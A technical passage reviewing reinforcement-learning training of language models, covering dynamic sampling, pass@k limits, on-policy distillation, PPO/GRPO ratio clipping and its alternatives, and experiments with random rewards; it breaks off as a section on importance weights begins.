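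*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a rule called dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. The main aim was to remove prompts the model had already mastered, which fill a growing share of each batch as training goes on. When the team added this rule to its other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 42 to 50.

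Discarding an all-wrong prompt loses nothing in that step, because its gradient was zero anyway. But easier prompts take its place in the batch, so training effort shifts toward them. The trainer keeps a prompt that the model gets right half the time nearly every time it draws it, but keeps one with a success rate of 0.0001 only about once in 625 draws. Someone who logged the all-wrong prompts could see which mistakes training isn't reaching.

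### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at larger $k$. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

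A model given many tries can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved in the GSM8K dataset. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Luck therefore explains little of the result on GSM8K.

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on the logic puzzles. These gains don't settle whether longer training can teach a model answers it never gave before, because single-attempt accuracy can also rise when a model more reliably gives correct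 answers that it used to give occasionally.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models from this NVIDIA series with their base model, using 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these changes are noise, since a model that solves a question only about once in that many samples may solve it in one test and miss it in another. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The gains weren't all noise either, since an earlier version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of samples shown.

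Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics data. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on what the model samples, kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks. DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%).

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample to a fixed limit. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in 128 tries each, and training with plain GRPO did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps,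 when almost no program passed every test. They continued from there with a pass/fail reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising sharply to nearly 100%.

Partial credit gets training started because failed programs no longer all score the same. After that, even rare successes can drive further learning. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, so a success rate of only 0.1% produces at least one success in more than half of the steps. Puzzles from one family also share a method, so a success on one helps with the others. The long plateau also fits the equation for "minus p", in which a small probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square.

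So training can exceed the base model's pass@k, but ordinary pass/fail training rarely does so on problems where every sample fails. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and don't show how far much larger training runs can go.

### Bringing the right answer within reach

If the model can't find a solution, trainers can give it the beginning of one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.4. The probability of getting the whole solution right is about 0.0001. If trainers supply the first five steps, the probability of getting the rest right rises to about 0.01, and a set of 16 samples contains a success about 15% of the time. Reverse curricula, which Cai and colleagues mention among earlier methods, start the model late in a solution like this, and can move the starting point back as the model improves. A hint in the prompt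 also raises the success rate, but the model must later manage without it. Neither method helps much with "Canberra", because a one-token answer has no beginning to supply short of the answer itself.

Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from the model they were training, then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it didn't solve at all. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to these 20 problems, ran GRPO, and did the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models had failed, but failed 38 that the base models had solved. The results of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely, and on AIME 2025 it raised one model from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than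 the new method did. The experiment also didn't test training on the teacher's solutions alone, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning added.

Mixing expert solutions directly into the reinforcement learning batches is another option, but those solutions are off-policy and need importance weights.

### When a teacher grades every token

On-policy distillation does not need a right answer among the samples. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) describes a version in which a token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01, and the student gives the reverse, a sampled "Sydney" has an advantage of about −4.6. Training then lowers the student's probability of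 "Sydney", even if all 16 of its answers are "Sydney".

This weakens the gate but doesn't remove it. The method minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages the gap between student and teacher over the student's own probabilities. In the two-answer model, if the teacher gives the right answer probability $q$, the push is

$$p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the push from ordinary reinforcement learning. The bracket is 9.2 in the example, so the push is 0.091, compared with 0.0099 for a pass/fail reward and 0.99 for NLL. With this teacher, raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.01 to one half takes about 14 units, not far from NLL's 5.6. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 790 units, far fewer than the 10,017 for a pass/fail reward but many more than the 10.2 for NLL.

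The student's outputs also determine which situations the teacher grades. If a proof needs an unusual first step, the teacher can assign a high probability to that step at the point where it belongs, but it can't grade the rest of the proof until the student generates the step. Reverse KL may further narrow the range of situations the student reaches. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), only 6.8% of the distilled student's tokens had high entropy, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

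Teachers disagree with students far more on some tokens than on others, so researchers have recently studied which tokens to train on. Selecting tokens with high student entropy captures those where the student is uncertain, but misses those where it is confident and wrong. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) selected tokens with low student entropy and strong disagreement from the teacher. Training on these tokens, fewer than 10% of the total, gave 76.1% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76.7% for all tokens. On travel planning, where one bad booking can ruin a plan, training on 20% of the tokens gave 12.6%, compared with 11.7% for all tokens.

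These closely resemble the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues masked to prevent forgetting. Here, though, the disagreement comes from a stronger model commenting on the student's own text, so it is more likely to be a correction than an unfamiliar wording.

*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even among these tokens only some are worth training on. Training brought the student closer to the teacher on tokens where most of the teacher's probability fell on the student's 16 most likely choices. For other tokens, the gain was small or even negative. Their method favours the first kind, and with 5% of the tokens it often did better than training on all of them. "Canberra" would be of the first kind because it is the student's second choice, but a right answer outside the top 16 usually would not.

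That again makes what the student learns depend on its own probabilities. The evidence for this is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues measured what students learned under reverse KL, which hardly pushes toward tokens to which the student gives very low probability. Xu and colleagues saw this weakness and ranked tokens by forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, but they still trained with reverse KL. In the two-answer model, training with forward KL pushes "Canberra" up by $q - p$, or 0.98. Some corrections that look unlearnable may therefore be unlearnable only with reverse KL.

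## Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO

Even when the policy does sample an unlikely right answer, PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses, can cut short what the model learns from it. The clip limits how far training on one batch can move a token's probability away from its value when the model sampled it. If $r$ is the token's importance ratio and $A$ its advantage, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr)$$

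The clip function replaces a ratio outside the bounds with the nearest bound. Trainers traditionally set both $\epsilon$ values to 0.2, which puts the bounds at 0.8 and 1.2. When the clipped term is the smaller one, the expression no longer depends on $r$, so the token contributes no gradient. There are four cases:

| | The ratio is above 1 | The ratio is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Training pushes the token up until the ratio passes 1.2, then stops | Training pushes the token up at any ratio |
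| Negative advantage | Training pushes the token down at any ratio | Training pushes the token down until the ratio passes 0.8, then stops |

Clipping only blocks updates that would move a token's probability further from its old value. If other updates have halved the probability of a token with a positive advantage, that advantage still contributes to the gradient, although the factor $r$ halves its weight. The probability can also move past the clipping bounds, because the update that crosses a bound takes full effect and updates on other tokens can move it further.

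At the first update on a batch every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. *DAPO* sampled 8,192 answers per batch and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512. Each answer was used in only one of the 16 updates, so by its turn its ratio could differ from 1 only because of updates on other answers. In such a set-up, clipping stops an answer from raising a rare correct token's probability only after updates on other answers in the batch have already raised it by a fifth. The next batch starts again from a ratio of 1.

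In practice, the first ratio can differ slightly from 1 because the generating software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs on a 30-billion-parameter model, with identical parameters in both. The ratio was highly volatile for low-probability tokens, so numerical differences alone can take such a token past a clipping bound.

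### Why rare tokens reach the upper bound first

A bound on the ratio limits the change in each token's probability in proportion to its current value. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token at 0.01 may rise to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the upper bound doesn't restrict it. As Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *DCPO*, the same is true of every token above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

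If each batch raises a token's probability by the full factor the bound allows, "Canberra" needs 22 batches to get from 0.01 to one half, and a token that starts at 0.0001 needs 47. DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper bound to 1.28, which reduces the 47 batches to 35. Under the original bound, a starting probability ten times lower adds about 13 batches, whereas under the loss $1 - p$ it multiplies the time by about ten. Clipping alone therefore slows learning fairly mildly, and at 0.0001 the wait for the policy to sample the token at all is much longer than the delay from clipping.

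The lower bound is proportional too, so a penalty can reduce a probable token's probability by a large amount in one batch. "Sydney" can fall from 0.99 to 0.79 before the clip stops the penalty. In the two-answer model, that raises "Canberra" to 0.21, about twenty times its old probability. Under the clip, penalizing "Sydney" can bring it below one half in four batches, while rewarding "Canberra" would take 22. With more than two possible answers, though, some of the probability that "Sydney" loses goes to other wrong answers.

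### Which tokens training clips

In experiments, the upper bound mostly affects unlikely tokens. The tokens it clipped in the DAPO experiments had a mean probability below 0.2. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter answers and found that the two bounds together clipped about 1% of tokens. Many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The clipped tokens had much lower probabilities than the rest, and those clipped at the upper bound also came from positions with higher entropy.

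Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often after 50 training steps. In answers with positive advantages, these included "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", along with numbers and mathematical symbols. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. But the first entry on the list is "the", and raw counts don't show whether GRPO clips "Wait" unusually often relative to how often the model writes it.

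Most tokens are too probable for the upper bound to affect them, so even a 1% clipping rate can affect a large share of the less probable tokens. Yang and colleagues found that after about 60 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, some 95% of the generated tokens had a probability above 0.9. If clipping affected 1% of such a model's tokens, all from the remaining 5%, it would affect one in five of those less probable tokens.

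Most of these tokens, however, come from positions where the model spreads its probability over several continuations, such as checking a step or moving on, rather than from confident conflicts. "Canberra" is a rare token at a position with low entropy. The policy seldom samples such tokens, so they rarely appear in counts of clipped tokens. The counts show that clipping affects the choice between lines of reasoning, but they are little help in judging how it affects isolated factual errors.

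### What each bound does to entropy

The two bounds have opposite effects on how varied the model's answers remain. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to how often a single token has most of the probability. When they began training a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions, and after 360 steps at 92% of positions. The tokens that pass either bound are therefore mostly rare alternatives. The upper bound stops rewards from making these alternatives more likely, which lowers entropy, while the lower bound stops penalties from eliminating them, which raises entropy.

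Their proof covers a simplified model in which every position has its own logits, so they also tested the claim on a real language model. They trained it for one update, made identical copies, and changed only the clipping in the next update. Clipping at the upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0016, and clipping at the lower bound raised it by about 0.0005. Entropy moved in the same directions in longer runs, with both random and real rewards.

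They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times under each setting. Removing the upper bound raised its average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy per attempt hardly changed (38.0% to 38.2%). Removing the lower bound reduced both measures, to 50.2% and 35.6%. So the upper bound seems mainly to keep the model from solving problems that it would otherwise solve only occasionally, and corrections depend on such occasional successes.

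### Limiting the change in probability instead

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. PPO does not clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the total probability, because the ratio is about 0.81.

The theory behind PPO requires a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may move from the one that generated the data. A common measure of this distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities. It also equals half the average of $|r - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks $|r - 1|$ only for the one token that was sampled, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

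Their replacement, DPPO, still blocks only pushes away from the old policy, but it does so when the distance itself exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Computing the distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. The distance is then

$$D = |\mu - \pi|$$

where $\mu$ is the sampled token's probability when the model produced it and $\pi$ is its probability now. With $\delta = 0.2$, a value from their larger experiments, "Canberra" can rise from 0.01 to 0.21 in one batch instead of 0.012. "Sydney" can fall from 0.99 to 0.79, the same as under PPO's clip. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens did no better.

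To see how much clipping holds back rare tokens, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with Clip-Higher, then removed both bounds for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. They then removed one bound at a time for these tokens:

- Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but brought no significant gain in speed.
- Removing only the lower bound made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the training reward fell.
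- Removing both gave fast and stable learning.

In this experiment, learning sped up most when training could fully penalise rare tokens in failed answers. This is surprising because clipping is usually criticised for blocking rewards for rare correct tokens. Penalising a rare token makes an already unlikely choice less likely, so it doesn't correct the model's preferred answer. The upper bound still matters because the penalties gradually remove the model's alternatives unless rewards can also make rare tokens more likely. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that removing the upper bound improves pass@32 more than average accuracy. But the evidence for treating the bounds separately comes from one small model trained on mathematics, so their relative importance may differ for other models and tasks.

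DPPO itself has broader support. In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, it learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after training with GRPO, and 80.9% after training with DPPO.

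### Why training needs some limit

The best defence of clipping also comes from the same study. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should eventually reach a perfect training score. Training without a trust region eventually collapsed despite the very low learning rates typical of this kind of work, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

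Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They found that they could prevent it by blocking penalties only on tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since the model sampled them. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking penalties only after a fall of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They think harsh penalties on tokens the model considers probable may damage what it has learned.

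This supports the lower bound of PPO's clip much more than the upper bound. When a token's probability falls by 0.5, the ratio is always 0.5 or less, so the usual lower bound of 0.8 would block all of these penalties, as long as trainers compute the ratio from the probabilities used in sampling. But it would also block a penalty on a token whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.007, which poses little danger to the model. The upper bound wasn't needed for stability in this test, since the smallest sufficient rule didn't restrict rewards.

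The harmful updates resemble corrections, since correcting a model that confidently gives a wrong answer requires a strong penalty on a probable token. In the "Sydney" case, however, the rule does little harm, because it blocks the penalty only once the probability of "Sydney" has fallen from 0.99 to 0.49. By then, "Canberra" is already the more likely answer in the two-answer model. Training can apply any further penalties in the next batch. A limit of this size can slow a correction within one batch, but it doesn't change where training ends up.

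It is also doubtful that most of the harmful updates were corrections. The penalty for a failed answer also falls on its correct tokens, which Zhang and colleagues suspected was happening in the Countdown collapse. In addition, the rule stopped working when Qi and colleagues measured the fall against probabilities recomputed by the training software. If learning had caused all the large falls, they should have shown up in the recomputed probabilities too, so some were probably disagreements between the two programs, with no mistake to correct. Qi and colleagues didn't sort the blocked penalties into deserved and undeserved ones, so the share of real corrections among them is unknown.

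### What the alternatives let through

The proposed fixes differ mainly in how they treat rare tokens. The table assumes that every batch takes a token exactly to its limit:

| Rule | Highest probability after one batch, starting at 0.01 | Batches from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Lowest probability after one batch, starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, bounds 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.012 | 47 | 0.79 |
| Clip-Higher, bounds 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.0128 | 35 | 0.79 |
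| DCPO | 0.05 | 7 | 0.79 |
| DPPO, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.21 | 3 | 0.79 |
| CISPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |

**Clip-Higher**, which raises only the upper bound, is the smallest change. The DAPO team left the lower bound at 0.8 because they expected that lowering it would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. When they added Clip-Higher to their recipe, the AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on its own in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It helped instruction-tuned models, but it had little effect on the entropy of base models and lowered their scores. Only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens were clipped, so a higher bound could change little. Among instruction-tuned models, the smaller one did best with an upper bound of 1.32, the highest tested, and the larger one with 1.28. Clip-Higher can also make a model's outputs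 too random. Qi and colleagues saw excessively high entropy with it in all five of their larger experiments.

**CISPO** never drops a token. It multiplies each token's gradient by the importance ratio but caps that multiplier, so a reward for "Canberra" still affects training no matter how much the word's probability has already risen. For penalties, Qi and colleagues describe only a cap, while Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From log π to π*, also describe a minimum multiplier. The version Qi and colleagues tested collapsed in the stability test and in a larger run with a 30-billion-parameter model. They suspect that the cap contributes to the collapse, since it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens.

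**Soft clipping** keeps a reduced push on tokens outside the bounds. One version, GPPO, holds the multiplier at the bound it has passed. Fu and colleagues warn that this is risky for penalties, because the push on a token's logit stays close to full strength even as the token's probability approaches zero. In their own method, DGPO, the multiplier shrinks as the probability falls, so a deserved penalty continues past the bound but weakens. For a penalised token that has dropped to 40% of its original probability, the multiplier is 0 under PPO, 0.8 under GPPO and 0.2 under the simplest form of DGPO.

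**Dynamic bounds** give rare tokens more room. In DCPO, the upper bound for a token with sampling probability $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{0.8}{q}}\right)$$

with a maximum of 10. This gives a bound of 5 at 0.01 and the usual 1.2 at 0.83. The lower bound is 0.5 for every token up to a probability of 0.64, so a penalised token at 0.6 can fall to 0.3 in one batch, compared with 0.48 under PPO. DCPO therefore loosens penalties on some fairly probable tokens too.

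Yang and colleagues found that DCPO clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, DCPO scored 45.2% and DAPO 42.4%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The two were practically tied with a 14-billion-parameter model, and DAPO was slightly ahead with a 3-billion-parameter model. DCPO also computes advantages and averages the loss differently, but on the 7-billion-parameter model its new clipping bounds alone were enough to beat DAPO.

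*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also widens the bounds for rare tokens, but tightens them for probable ones. It limits penalties on probable tokens because the probability they lose may go to other wrong tokens. One of its schedules applies the wider upper bound mainly early in training, to encourage variety, and the wider lower bound mainly later, to reduce it. In the "Canberra" example, the early phase makes it easier to reward the right answer, and the later phase makes it harder to penalise "Sydney".

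## Training on random rewards as a test of whether clipping favours old behaviour

In ordinary training, the rewards and the clipping rule change the policy at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of clipping. Researchers can remove the information from the rewards by giving each answer a 1 or a 0 at random, with equal probability, whether or not it is right. If accuracy or entropy still moves in a consistent direction over many runs, the cause must be the training rule, the model or the prompts.

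When rewards are random and there is no clipping, the average gradient is zero, as Mao, Yu and colleagues prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). This is because swapping all the ones and zeros in a group reverses every advantage, and both versions are equally likely. Even a good model gets no average benefit from having mostly right answers rewarded, because most of the penalised answers are right too. The policy still moves, because each batch pushes it and the pushes add up to a random walk. A single run can therefore gain or lose a lot by luck, so detecting a bias takes many runs.

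Clipping breaks the symmetry between random rewards and penalties. Once a token's importance ratio passes 1.2, clipping blocks rewards but not penalties, so random rewards push the token's probability down on average. Below 0.8, clipping blocks penalties but not rewards, so the average push is upward. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can't reach the upper bound, so it only gets the upward push. A rare token gets both, and the downward push is stronger because the ratio multiplies the gradient. In the running example, clipping would favour "Sydney" over "Canberra" even though the rewards favour neither.

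### Large gains from coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random, with probability 0.5, raised it by 21.4. Random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also led to large gains, though at different speeds.

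Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly did not improve or got worse when trained on random rewards. Even the Qwen model barely improved on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so the habit could account for about 15 points of the 21.4-point improvement.

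Writing code made other models less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. A training rule that strengthens existing habits would therefore help the first model and hurt Qwen2.5-7B, regardless of the rewards.

To test whether clipping was responsible, Shao and colleagues trained without it in three set-ups. In one they switched it off in the software, and in the other two they made only one update per batch of answers, which keeps every ratio at 1, so nothing is clipped. Code use and accuracy rose with clipping, but the runs without it didn't reproduce this pattern in 650 steps. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping amplifies behaviour the model already favours. But when they repeated the unclipped training with different random seeds, the results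 varied widely and some runs improved. This weakens the comparison, because an unclipped run may fail to improve just by chance.

### Doubts about the baseline and the test questions

The starting score of 49.4% may understate what the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting, and *Spurious Rewards* is the first case they list. If changing the prompt can produce nearly the same improvement, training on random rewards may only have moved the model away from a poor way of answering.

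Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, also doubt that random rewards improve reasoning. They use random rewards to test training algorithms, since an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave performance unchanged when rewards are random. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient, behaved as expected. In their experiments, random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm, and they attribute the reported gains to shortcuts in the algorithms and flaws in evaluation. However, their results don't directly refute those of Shao and colleagues, because they used one fifth the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

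The model's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Contamination is compatible with the clipping explanation. The model already tends to produce solutions it has memorised, so clipping could amplify them just as it could amplify a habit of writing code. Contamination would explain why the amplified answers were right, but not why random rewards amplified them.

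### How large the clipping effect can be

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and nearly the same settings, but with a prompt that asked for the final answer in a box. Clipping was active for only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never for more than 0.2%.

They also derived a bound on its effect. For one answer, they split the training objective into the part that would exist without clipping, $N$, and the correction that clipping at the upper bound adds, $C$. With their settings,

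$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|N|}{\mathbb{E}\,|C|} \ge 17$$

so the correction is typically at most a seventeenth of the unclipped part. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound alone doesn't establish this, because it compares typical sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages out to zero, but the correction may not. The total of random contributions grows with the square root of their number, while the total of consistent ones grows in proportion to it. If the correction always pointed the same way and was as large as the bound allows, its total would match that of the unclipped part after about 300 answers (17 squared), and a batch of 128 prompts with 16 answers each contains 2,048. Real corrections surely aren't that consistent, but a small, steady bias could still matter over a whole run.

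Their experiments are stronger evidence that the gains didn't depend on clipping. Over several runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also tried clipping bounds tighter than the usual 20%, with six runs per setting. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 however strict the clipping was. A Llama 8B model distilled from a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. Clipping prevented such collapses.

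### Entropy falls with clipping and rises without it

In the runs by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This fits the earlier finding by Park and colleagues that the upper bound lowers entropy by more than the lower bound raises it.

Chen and colleagues use a two-answer policy to explain why the rise occurs without clipping, even though the coin tosses favour no answer. Small random updates raise the policy's entropy on average if one answer has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. Suppose an update moves the lead of "Sydney" over "Canberra" up or down by 1 with equal chance, starting from 4.6. The probability of "Canberra" becomes either 0.0037 or 0.027, which averages 0.015, up from 0.01. Average entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.074. A very confident policy has much more room to lose confidence than to gain it, so random updates slightly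 weaken a confident error on average, and clipping works against this effect.

Lower entropy didn't reliably bring higher accuracy, however. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. When Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, clipping still lowered its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. On hard problems the model puts most of its probability on wrong answers, so becoming more certain can make those answers even more likely.

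Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Consider a group of 16 answers, 8 of them right. With correct rewards, the right answers' scores, measured from the group mean, add up to 4. If coin tosses set the rewards instead, the sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 14 answers are right, the standard deviation is only 0.66, which helps explain why stronger models had smoother training curves. But the average is still 0, so the calculation doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. The standard deviation is also 0.66 when only 2 answers are right.

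### The same answers and coin tosses, but different learners

Mao and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the model being trained. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The first was saved at the end of pretraining and the second 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, which uses more high-quality and task-focused text, including school mathematics. Each checkpoint wrote answers to arithmetic word problems, and the team trained both checkpoints on each set of answers with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates per run, without ratio clipping.

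| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy at the start | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average with either set of answers. Both learners saw the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards, so the difference must come from the learners themselves. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many of the answers are right, so it can't by itself account for the difference.

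Luck strongly affected these averages, though. On the answers from the end of pretraining, the later checkpoint did better in only 6 of the 16 pairs and worse in 9, and most of its mean gain came from a single run that reached 80%. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint changed more on those answers, whether for better or worse.

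The results also depend on the scoring rule, because the models sometimes answered a question and then made up another one, and the main scorer could pick up a number from the second. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the new question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. The later checkpoint still improved on average under this rule, while the earlier one got worse. So the learner's state affects how it responds to random updates, but the experiment doesn't identify which property matters. Part of the change is also in how the models present their answers.

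In an older set of experiments, Mao and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with clipping switched on, but every token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping never took effect. Of 30 runs with random rewards, 5 gained more than ten points and 7 lost more than ten. One run rose from 16% to 85.5%. Large gains and large losses can therefore both occur without clipping, as one would expect from a random walk.

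### Which claims coin tosses can test

Random rewards are a good way to test whether clipping sharpens the policy, or concentrates probability on fewer answers. They favour no answer, so a consistent difference in entropy between clipped and unclipped runs must come from clipping. Evidence from Park and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues supports the claim that clipping sharpens the policy in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

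Researchers can also use random rewards to test whether this sharpening explains the gains in accuracy, if they compare many runs with and without clipping. The results so far are evidence against it as a general explanation, because models also improved when clipping was off or inactive and when entropy rose. Sharpening may still have contributed in the runs by Shao and colleagues, where the model's most common approach happened to be a good one.

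Random rewards can't test whether clipping discards true corrections, because they carry no information about which answers are right. If "Canberra" earns a reward by chance, it was just as likely to earn a penalty, so blocking the reward loses no information about Australia. The low clipping rate in these experiments also doesn't show that clipping rarely blocks corrections. Random updates to the same token tend to cancel out, while correct rewards keep raising the probability of a rare right answer and can take it to the clipping bound sooner. Testing whether clipping discards corrections requires correct rewards, a change in the clipping bounds alone, and a record of which blocked updates were right. The experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the bounds for rare tokens met the first two requirements but didn't include that record.

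## Importance weights on data from other models and older policies

When a policy almost never gives the right answer, trainers can get that answer from another source, such as a stronger model or an older version of the same model. This data is off-policy, and the standard remedy is to multiply each answer's update by its importance ratio. With exact ratios, the policy learns the answer no faster, on average, than it would from its own samples.

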